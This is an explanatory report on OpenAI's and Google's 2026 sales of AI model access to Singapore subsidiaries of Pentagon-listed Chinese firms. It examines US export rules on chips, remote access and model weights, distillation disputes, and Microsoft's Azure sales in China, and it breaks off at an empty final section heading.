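# OpenAI's and Google's sales of AI to the Singapore units of blacklisted Chinese companies

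## What OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology groups. Alibaba's main businesses are online retail and cloud computing, Baidu's is a search engine, and Tencent's are the messaging app WeChat and video games. All three also build AI models, so they compete with OpenAI and Google.

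The three parent companies are on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it says are Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The listing does not by itself bar anyone from selling them AI services, and the sales were legal. *The Singapore side door*, published by The Next Web, presented that legality as the problem, because a group blacklisted by the Pentagon could buy some of America's best AI as long as it bought in the right country.

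### What a customer buys

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting an enormous collection of numbers, called the model weights, until it gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, copy it and alter it, and the developer cannot stop them. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models.

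Customers usually get access through an API, a software interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the provider's computers. A developer opens an account and receives a secret key. The developer's software can then send the model, for example, a contract to translate or code to repair, and receive the answer over the internet. The provider normally charges by the amount of text sent and received. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a finished product that a person types into. When OpenAI cut off API access from China in 2024, GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that developers there could no longer use OpenAI's technology to build their own tools.

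A customer with API access therefore never has a copy of the model. The provider can inspect the customer's requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Once the account is closed, the customer keeps only the answers it has already received.

Those answers are also valuable in themselves because they can be used for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, stores the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the stronger model's weights. OpenAI and Google both forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models. How much it helps Chinese developers is disputed.

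A subsidiary is a company that another company owns or controls. It is a separate legal person with its own registration, and it signs its own contracts. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is on paper a Singaporean business, even though its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, runs its affairs from Hangzhou. It is not unusual for companies on either side of this trade to have a unit in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both opened applied AI labs there within the past year, and that Tencent was among the Chinese companies investing more in the country.

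### The answers to the Financial Times

OpenAI explained its policy in more detail than Google did. It blocks direct access to its models from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies buy access elsewhere, provided it can apply its safeguards there and monitor how they use the models. The Next Web and The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) both quoted OpenAI's stated reason: "we don't think nationality alone should decide access".

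OpenAI chose to block China in 2024. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools*, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that year that the company would do more to stop API traffic from regions it does not support. GZERO Media noted that no government on either side of the Pacific had ordered the move. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators got round the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts for a covert campaign against American data centres, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

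Google answered more generally, telling the Financial Times that its AI services are available in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under usage policies that prohibit distillation. It added that location restrictions are not enough on their own because a sophisticated user can get round them. Combs (2026) reported in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* that on 10 July Google also pointed to its "strong protections".

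OpenAI said that certain Chinese-owned companies may buy its products, so presumably others may not. Google instead said where its products are on sale and what rules buyers must follow. It is not entirely clear whether both companies provide access through Hong Kong as well as Singapore. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* said they do, but The Next Web mentioned Hong Kong only in describing Google's terms. Either way, the confirmations concern Singapore companies.

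Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not reply to the newspaper's questions, according to The Next Web. Alibaba is separately contesting its place on the Pentagon's 1260H list in a US court, where it has called the designation "arbitrary and capricious". That case does not address what Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary bought or why.

### The June suspension

After the Financial Times approached it, OpenAI disclosed that in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, according to *OpenAI і Google продавали ШІ китайським компаніям із чорного списку Пентагону* in Ukraine's Економічна правда. OpenAI said it had reported the activity to the US government.

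Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026), like the other accounts, describes the suspension narrowly, as one of API access for Alibaba-affiliated users. None of the accounts mentions a suspension of Baidu or Tencent, or of any customer by Google. It is unclear whether the "affiliated users" were the Singapore subsidiary itself, other parts of the group, or people OpenAI had linked to Alibaba in some other way. If they were the subsidiary, OpenAI's safeguards had caught a customer it had chosen to accept; otherwise, the episode reveals little about how the permitted customers behaved.

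OpenAI also did not specify, in what these outlets reported, whether the measure covered ChatGPT accounts or access bought through another company. In an earlier case, in December 2023, OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, after a journalist reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's GPT models in training a competing model. OpenAI called ByteDance's use of its API minimal. But most of ByteDance's use of GPT ran through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, according to The Verge Today's *Openai suspends bytedances account after it used gpt* (2023), and the reporter had to ask Microsoft separately whether it would also suspend ByteDance. OpenAI's suspension ended only ByteDance's direct access. It is unknown whether Alibaba also had access through another company in 2026.

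The suspicion also comes only from OpenAI. The coverage includes no count of accounts or requests and no description of what OpenAI's monitors saw, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the case was. Other AI companies were also looking for this kind of activity. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information on distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft. OpenAI and Google were both supplying Chinese-owned companies in Singapore when the Financial Times asked them about it in July.

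### The 25,000 fake accounts

Many summaries of the affair cite figures of about 25,000 fake accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges. Those figures come from the American developer Anthropic and concern its Claude models, not OpenAI or Google.

Anthropic made the accusation in a letter of 10 June 2026 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior opposition member of the Senate Banking Committee. According to The Standard of Hong Kong, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had run the campaign. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

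The 28.8 million exchanges don't show how much the Singapore subsidiaries bought from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from its frontier models, so by Anthropic's account the exchanges came from impostors breaking a ban, whereas OpenAI allowed its Singapore customers to use its models. The two cases are easy to confuse because the letter and OpenAI's suspension came in the same month and both involved Alibaba and suspected distillation.

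Anthropic had made an accusation with very similar numbers in February 2026. It said that three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reported that OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

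### What the companies did not disclose

The confirmations establish that a commercial relationship existed. They leave out nearly everything that would show how important it was.

The outlets wrote of "advanced" or "frontier" AI without naming any product that the three groups had bought. The rules at the time don't establish which models these were either. The Next Web reported that the rules blocked direct access to a handful of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Економічна правда reported that Washington had lifted its export limits on Anthropic's leading models, so the models available to a Singapore customer may have changed from month to month.

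It is unclear which company sold to which customers. "OpenAI and Google supply Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent" could mean that each seller serves all three groups, or only that the two between them do. The coverage includes no breakdown by customer, and no starting date, volume of use or sum of money. The confirmations are consistent with anything from a few engineers trying out a rival's product to a contract worth many millions of dollars a year.

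The names of the subsidiaries would help, because an online shop that uses an American model to answer its customers is in a very different position from a unit that works alongside the group's own model developers. Alibaba, for instance, owns both Lazada, an online retailer based in Singapore, and a cloud business that sells AI services in the region. The coverage does not indicate whether either was the customer.

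OpenAI's block applies to direct access from mainland China. A group with offices in both China and Singapore could in principle route requests from staff in Hangzhou or Shenzhen through a server in Singapore, and they would look like Singaporean traffic to the provider. Neither seller disclosed whether any of the three did this or whether the contracts allowed it. OpenAI also did not explain how it decides which Chinese-owned companies to admit or what its monitoring consists of. The lack of detail about monitoring is perhaps the most important omission, because OpenAI's argument for selling relies on that monitoring.

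The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, listed the sales in its incident monitor. Nobody had reported actual harm from them by then. The entry, *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, classes the sales as a hazard, meaning a plausible source of future harm. A language model wrote that classification from press coverage, so it adds no evidence about what the customers did.

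### After July

OpenAI's later public moves against distillation concerned other companies or its customers in general. On 30 September 2026 it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Its new usage policies were due to take effect on 20 November. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on a wave of account closures, the policies restrict the use of OpenAI's models and their output to train substitute models, and require intermediaries that pass on access to obtain approval.

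The rule on intermediaries is the most relevant to the Singapore customers, because without it a suspended company could come back through a reseller. The rule alone would not exclude these customers, because a subsidiary that buys from OpenAI under its own name, with OpenAI's permission, is not using an intermediary.

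## What US law forbids and why the sales were legal

In July 2026 a Chinese-owned company in Singapore needed a US government licence to buy advanced AI chips, but not to pay OpenAI or Google for answers from a model running on thousands of those chips. The Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, the focus of headlines about the sales, did not affect whether a licence was needed in either case.

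The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets the relevant rules. Congress and BIS designed those controls mainly for goods that cross a border, so the legality of the sales depends largely on whether using a computer remotely counts as an export.

### The Pentagon's 1260H list

The list takes its name from section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2021 fiscal year, which requires the Pentagon to publish, every year until 2030, the names of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if the Chinese armed forces own or control it, or if it acts on their behalf. It also qualifies if the Pentagon finds that it contributes to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military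 use. Certain government research support, or a site in a designated industrial zone, can count towards that finding, so a company need not make weapons to be listed.

At first a listing was mostly a warning to investors and business partners. A later defence law barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies or companies they control. That ban took effect on 30 June 2026, only days before the Financial Times published its report. From June 2027 it will also cover listed companies' goods and services that reach the Pentagon through other suppliers. These rules limit what the Pentagon buys and do not stop an American company from selling to Alibaba. A listing also does not require exporters to get a licence.

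The Pentagon added Tencent to the list in January 2025. Alibaba and Baidu were not on it then, but both were by July 2026.

Alibaba's lawsuit was before a US court that July. Alibaba called its listing "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for overturning a federal agency's decision. The judge asks whether the agency reasoned properly from the evidence it had, which is easier for the agency than proving its case afresh. Earlier challenges had mixed results. The phone maker Xiaomi won a court order in 2021 against its place on a predecessor of the list, and the Pentagon then removed it. In 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the listings of the drone maker DJI and of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

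A win would free Alibaba from the contracting ban and some of the stigma. It would not make it easier for Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary to buy chips, because the chip rules depend on where the parent company is headquartered.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's own blacklist, the Entity List, does restrict exports. BIS adds companies that it has reason to believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by its entry needs a licence, wherever in the world the shipment starts.

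In October 2023, for example, BIS added 13 entities in China to the Entity List for developing advanced computing chips, the National Law Review reported. BIS also marked their entries with footnote 4, which extends the restriction to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology. A 1260H listing has no comparable effect on trade.

The three groups were on a different blacklist, but the sales would probably have been legal even if they had been on the Entity List. That list restricts exports, and BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export. A separate rule on affiliates owned 50% or more governs whether a parent's entry would also cover its Singapore subsidiary.

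### One company, four requests

Suppose a company registered in Singapore has Singaporean staff and a Singaporean bank account, but its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, China. The US export rules place China in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong, and BIS treats Macau the same way.

The company wants to use advanced American AI and might try to get it in four ways. The table omits the restrictions that the US government placed on a few specific models in 2026.

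| What the company wants | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To buy advanced chips | Licence needed, because its parent is in China | Licence needed, because of its parent and also because the chips are going to Singapore |
| To rent chips in a data centre outside China | No licence needed for the rental | Licence needed if the data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to such customers |
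| To obtain a closed model's weights | A licence requirement existed but BIS did not enforce it | BIS had repealed the requirement |
| To call the model through an API | No licence needed | No licence needed if the model runs in the United States, and probably none for ordinary use elsewhere |

### Buying chips

Export controls traditionally depend on destination, so a Chinese group could in principle have bought chips through a subsidiary in Singapore that it could not import into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route when it took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then, an exporter has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer itself is located. The rule applied to the Singapore company in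 the example nearly three years before questions arose about its API account.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide license requirement for exports of advanced chips. For the more powerful class of chips, the rule removed the headquarters requirement from its original place in the regulations and made it part of the worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters could then reasonably ask whether the headquarters requirement still applied to those chips.

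The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS reasoned that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the newer rule had never suspended the requirement. Exporters still needed licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere outside the United States.

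BIS presented this as a clarification. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* described it as closing an opening that the Commerce Department had created in May 2025, and reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. The guidance gives that account some support. In it, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice. That reassurance would hardly have been necessary if every exporter had already understood the rule.

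The US government can also approve sales that require a licence. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain semiconductors going to China and Macau. Some sellers ignore the rules. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated from their data on the chip supply chain that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

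That smuggling is the reason for the second requirement in the December column. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are unusually likely to be passed on to someone else. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

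This changes little for the company in the example, which already needed a licence because of its parentage. It mainly affects buyers with no declared Chinese owner, which could previously take delivery in Singapore without a licence. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Under this part of the rule, Google can therefore still equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor would need one.

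### Renting chips in a data centre

A company that wants to train a model needs to use chips for some weeks or months, but it does not need to own them. A data-centre operator in Malaysia can buy and install the chips, then let a customer in Beijing run programs on them over a network. Until November 2026, this arrangement, called remote access, was the easiest lawful way for a Chinese company to use chips that it could not buy.

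The sales were lawful because of a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS confirmed this position in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both decisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Because the hardware stays in the data centre when a customer rents a server, the operator could give remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could go only under licence.

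Chinese AI companies rented computing power abroad on a large scale. A Wall Street Journal investigation, relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, found that giant data centres across Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading developers. BIS was studying the practice by August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, linked the review to Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, whose release had drawn attention to such rentals.

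There is some doubt about how much of this was legal. The rules did not cover the rental, but somebody first had to export the chips to Malaysia, and the headquarters requirement applied to chips "for" Chinese-headquartered entities. A prosecutor might argue that chips bought to fill a hall reserved for one Chinese tenant were for that tenant. BIS took a position on past deployments of this general kind in the November rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls BIS's assertions "significant but contestable".

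#### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, with public comment open until 19 January 2027. BIS published the rule but attributed its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

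The rule regulates the supply of chips, not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to export or re-export an advanced chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the supplier knows that the chip will be used in a data centre covered by the rule. The rule covers data centres that provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS decides applications case by case.

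If a data centre starts to supply Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already supplying them before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Suppliers must also look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so registering in Singapore no longer helps a Chinese group to rent at scale.

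"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in the US export rules. To get it, one takes the number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

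1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers of eight chips each. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed it.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same TPP. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on its cluster. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s would need about five months. A customer just under the threshold could therefore still train a model of the kind that startled American investors in early 2025, but could not come close to the scale at which developers train frontier models at the end of 2026.

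Splitting the work among several small rentals may not keep a customer below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance their workloads as one. Rented chips are most useful for a large training run when they are networked this way, which also makes them most likely to be counted together.

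The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show a user. BIS gave online retailers and social media companies as examples and judged that their systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to Alibaba's shopping sites and Tencent's WeChat. It is also awkward for data-centre operators to apply, because the same chips can run a shopping recommender and later train a language model.

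The rule had effects within weeks. By 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These reports are early and several are second-hand, and they may describe a pause while companies study the rule rather than a lasting withdrawal.

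Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A rule about exported chips does not apply to chips that stay in the country. A bill on remote access could change this. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that the bill had already passed the House of Representatives, but it was not law.

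### Obtaining the weights

A developer loses control of a model once somebody else has its weights. For a few months in 2025, it looked as if weights would be the most tightly restricted of the four items.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few if any models had reached when the rule came out. It exempted models whose weights anyone could already download. Sending a covered model's weights to the Singapore company would have required a licence.

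BIS never enforced the control on model weights. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which included the control, but the rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months. In July 2026, the control therefore applied to the Singapore company only on paper. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including, according to Morrison Foerster, the entry for model weights (4E091).

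A transfer of weights would still be an export in the ordinary sense, since a file would leave the United States and a foreign company would hold it. The requirement specific to weights is gone, but general rules could apply, including the Entity List if the recipient were on it. The weights of OpenAI's and Google's leading models stay out of Chinese hands mainly because the two companies do not sell them and try to prevent their theft.

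### Calling the model through an API

An API lets customers use a model without receiving the chips or the weights. In July 2026 the export rules did not cover such a service, for much the same reason that they did not cover rented chips. Wiley describes a series of advisory opinions on hosted software, which stays on the supplier's server while customers use it over the internet. In these opinions, BIS held that no export took place when an American company let people abroad use such software, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An API fits this description fairly well. The customer's secret key identifies the account but does not unlock a copy of the model.

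The sales that OpenAI and Google confirmed were legal for two reasons. The 1260H list does not restrict what American companies sell, and the export rules did not treat this kind of sale as an export. The customers' Singapore addresses mattered under OpenAI's own policy, which blocks mainland China and was stricter about location than the general export rules. On BIS's reasoning about hosted software, an address in Shanghai would not by itself have made the service an export.

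By December, whether a sale was legal depended partly on where the model ran. If OpenAI processes a request from Singapore at a data centre in Texas, the November rule doesn't apply, because it covers only chips that have left the United States. A Chinese-owned company can lawfully use an entire American data centre from abroad, so occasionally using a few chips there to answer a question should be lawful too.

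Legality is harder to determine when a model runs in an overseas data centre, because it depends on whether answering API requests amounts to giving a Chinese-headquartered company access to computing power. Both providers have reasons to serve Asian customers from nearby, since answers arrive faster. The exemption for American companies does not settle the question, because it applies to the licences for shipping chips to the five countries, not to the separate licence for data centres with Chinese customers.

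Some of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) explanation of the rule would support a yes. BIS wrote of "direct or indirect access" and of computing power provided "to or for" a company. Each answer from a model requires work by a chip, and the customer pays for that work. BIS was also concerned about running advanced models, not only training them, and an API customer is in a sense having a model run on its behalf.

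The rule's stated purpose suggests that it probably doesn't cover API access. BIS wanted to stop companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", and it described the new control as an extension of the existing limits on supplying them with chips. A company that rents chips can train its own model on them, whereas an API customer can at most make the limited adjustments to existing models that some providers offer. According to Wiley, the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote use without entirely overturning it, which is at least consistent with leaving the treatment of hosted software unchanged.

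The threshold makes the dispute less urgent. Even on the broad reading, a provider would need a licence only if its data centre devoted the equivalent of more than 758 H100s to Chinese-owned customers. A provider worried about approaching that level could send those customers' requests to the United States instead, which would add a short delay. The rule seems unlikely to end API sales of the kind reported in July, although it might well affect where providers process the requests.

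### Whether "gap" is the right word

BIS considered remote computing in 2009, decided that it fell outside the export rules and said so again in 2014. When it tightened the chip rules in 2023, it extended them to Chinese subsidiaries everywhere but still left chip rental alone. The Next Web called the sales a gap in US export controls, which suggests an oversight, but the record on rented chips does not really support that. Parekh argues that the Malaysian data centres were mostly the product of a system the US government had chosen for good reasons. Whether or not the reasons were good, officials tolerated the practice for years before they stopped it.

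It is less clear whether the government chose to allow API sales. In January 2025 it decided that the weights of the most advanced closed models needed protecting, and it then decided not to enforce that protection. Neither decision would have affected the Singapore sales, because API customers never receive the weights. BIS settled its general position on hosted software years before there were language models worth copying. In 2009 a company that used a program on someone else's server got its accounts done or its simulation run, but it did not get material from which it could build a competing program. The officials who wrote the early opinions can't have considered that possibility, so they did not really choose to allow it.

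The government had a better opportunity to choose in November 2026, when the sales had been public for four months and the Treasury and the National Security Council were rewriting the rules on remote access with Chinese-owned customers specifically in mind. Their rule sets its limit in units of chip performance and makes chip suppliers and data centres responsible for keeping to it. That looks like a decision to keep controlling hardware. A practical argument for it is that chips are physical objects from a few manufacturers, so they are easier to count than a model's answers.

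Morrison Foerster says the long-term aim of the chip controls is to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power they need to develop and deploy frontier models. Given that aim, selling access to a finished model is a gap in the controls only if the model's answers can replace some of the computing power a Chinese developer would otherwise need.

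## The case for selling to Chinese-owned companies outside China

OpenAI and Google pointed out that the sales were legal, but both also implied that a customer's behaviour matters more than its owner. OpenAI objected to judging by "nationality alone", and Google emphasised its usage policies.

Neither company argued the point at length, but it is fairly easy to see how the argument would go.

### Judging customers by what they do

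A company's ownership reveals little about how it will use a model. Tencent took full ownership of Riot Games, a video game studio in Los Angeles, in 2015. A Riot programmer who asks a model to repair code is doing what programmers at other studios do. A strict ownership rule would shut out both that programmer and an engineer working on Tencent's own language model, though their positions are very different. Chinese groups also have ordinary reasons to set up abroad. Fortune (2026) quoted Gargeshwari, whose customers include Chinese companies, as saying that some of their researchers cannot leave China without telling the government, so these companies need a Singapore office with local staff.

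A provider can also stop serving a customer it no longer trusts. OpenAI can close an account in minutes, whereas an exporter that ships a chip to the wrong buyer will not get it back. OpenAI can therefore take a chance on customers that a chip exporter would be reckless to supply.

The sellers could add that some refused customers will open accounts under false names or buy through a reseller, and the provider will then know less about them than if it had sold to them openly. Google's remark about sophisticated users fits this argument. But a group with an approved account can run hidden accounts too, so selling openly reduces the motive for deception without removing it.

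The value of the customer's location is less obvious. OpenAI's monitoring software can presumably read a request from Shanghai as easily as one from Singapore. Singapore's advantage may be mostly legal, since the subsidiary has a bank account and perhaps other assets there, and OpenAI could ask a court to enforce the contract. That would help little if the subsidiary had passed a model's answers to developers in Hangzhou, because the parent would have the benefit but OpenAI's contract would be with the subsidiary.

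### OpenAI's rules since 2024

OpenAI offers its services only in certain countries, which in 2024 did not include China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. Until then it had enforced this policy lightly, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. It blocked requests when it detected a VPN or a similar trick, but it seems to have answered many other API requests from unsupported countries. That year it warned users in China that they would lose API access on 9 July.

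Chinese developers competed for the customers OpenAI was dropping. Baidu offered them 50 million free tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text, and promised more to match their remaining OpenAI credit. Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million. Two years later, the Singapore subsidiaries of both groups were buying American AI.

In 2024, Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, announced that customers in Hong Kong could keep using them through its cloud platform, Azure, although OpenAI did not officially support Hong Kong. For customers in the rest of China, Microsoft published a guide to switching to an equivalent service offered by 21Vianet, its Chinese partner.

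OpenAI still blocked mainland China in 2026. The July confirmations revealed that OpenAI made an exception for certain Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, though it is unclear how long it had done so. The 2024 cut-off was based on users' location, so it may never have affected a subsidiary in Singapore.

*Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a June 2026 Bloomberg article by Ford and Hawkins, reports that OpenAI cites fear of intellectual property theft and harmful uses as its reasons for not selling in China. These reasons are hard to reconcile with selling to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, because neither risk depends much on where a customer's office is. If OpenAI worries that a group in Hangzhou will copy its models, it has to explain why a subsidiary that answers to the same managers is safer. OpenAI says it can apply safeguards abroad, so the case for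 these sales depends on how well those safeguards work.

Both companies forbid distillation, but they seem to differ on who may hold an account. DeepLearning.AI listed Google in 2024 among the American AI companies that did not operate in China, yet a Chinese-owned buyer of Google's services in Singapore or Hong Kong apparently has to meet the same conditions as anyone else there. OpenAI accepts only some of these buyers, so it must consider ownership and then something else. Without OpenAI's criteria, "nationality alone" could mean that Chinese ownership counts heavily against an applicant or hardly at all.

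### Microsoft's larger business

Companies in mainland China can buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, although OpenAI won't sell to them itself. In a joint statement with OpenAI in February, Microsoft (2026) confirmed that it held a licence to OpenAI's models and that customers could buy API access from either company. Azure was the only cloud platform for "stateless" API access, in which the server keeps no memory of earlier requests. A Singapore subsidiary's requests could therefore have run in the same data centres whichever company it paid. But Microsoft sets its own policy on selling the models in China, so the choice of seller determined whose rules applied.

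ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years, mostly for OpenAI models, people familiar with the matter told Ford and Hawkins. The same people said Tencent, the payments company Ant Group and the delivery company Meituan were also significant buyers of AI models through Azure. All four companies train their own models.

Reports of ByteDance's spending often don't distinguish what it pays for OpenAI's models from its total payments to Microsoft, which include ordinary storage and computing.

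| Reported amount | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $20 million a month | TikTok's access to OpenAI models through Microsoft | March 2024 |
| More than $1 billion a year | All of ByteDance's spending on Microsoft AI and cloud services | Expected rate in June 2026 |
| About $500 million extra | More Azure services, mainly to use OpenAI models | Under negotiation in November 2026 |

The first figure comes from a source who spoke to The Information, an American technology news outlet, according to another outlet's article on the website techyes. It equals about $240 million a year, which was then nearly a quarter of the revenue of Microsoft's cloud AI business. It is the only one of the three figures limited to payments already being made for OpenAI models. The share of the later $1 billion that goes to OpenAI models is unknown.

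In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, informed employees that no other sales territory matched China for growth in AI revenue on Azure. That revenue had risen in China by 400% in the year to June 2024 and roughly tripled the year after, about a fifteenfold increase in two years. Bloomberg did not report the starting figure. Althoff was proud of the growth, and told staff that Microsoft was "the one company bringing those two places together", meaning the American west coast and the Chinese east coast.

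Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that China brought in only about 1.5% of the company's revenue in 2024, which would be about $3.7 billion. A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told Ford and Hawkins that the company also stayed in China to keep up with Chinese innovations and serve multinational customers.

Microsoft takes precautions. Under its agreements with OpenAI, it does not host the models in its data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, for fear of theft, so customers in China use the internet to reach models hosted in places such as Singapore. In China it sells only to established companies, not to individual developers, in keeping with local regulations. It also uses automated monitoring to help prevent customers from building competing products, but it does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others, according to people familiar with the process.

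OpenAI has at times complained privately to Microsoft that it does too little to stop Chinese companies from copying OpenAI's models. Ford and Hawkins could not find out what changes, if any, OpenAI had asked for, and both companies declined to comment.

People familiar with the buyers' businesses said much of the spending supports their expansion outside China, where ByteDance's TikTok, for example, has most of its audience. Ant Group said it develops its own models and does not rely on outside ones for its core products. ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and it is unclear what they do with the models.

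OpenAI's case depends on OpenAI choosing its customers and monitoring what they do. Microsoft's sales weaken that case because Microsoft chooses the customers on Azure and, by the available accounts, monitors them. Tencent was buying AI models through Azure in June, a month before the reports about its Singapore subsidiary. If OpenAI had closed Tencent's account for misusing its API, Tencent might have remained a Microsoft customer.

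### The ByteDance talks of November 2026

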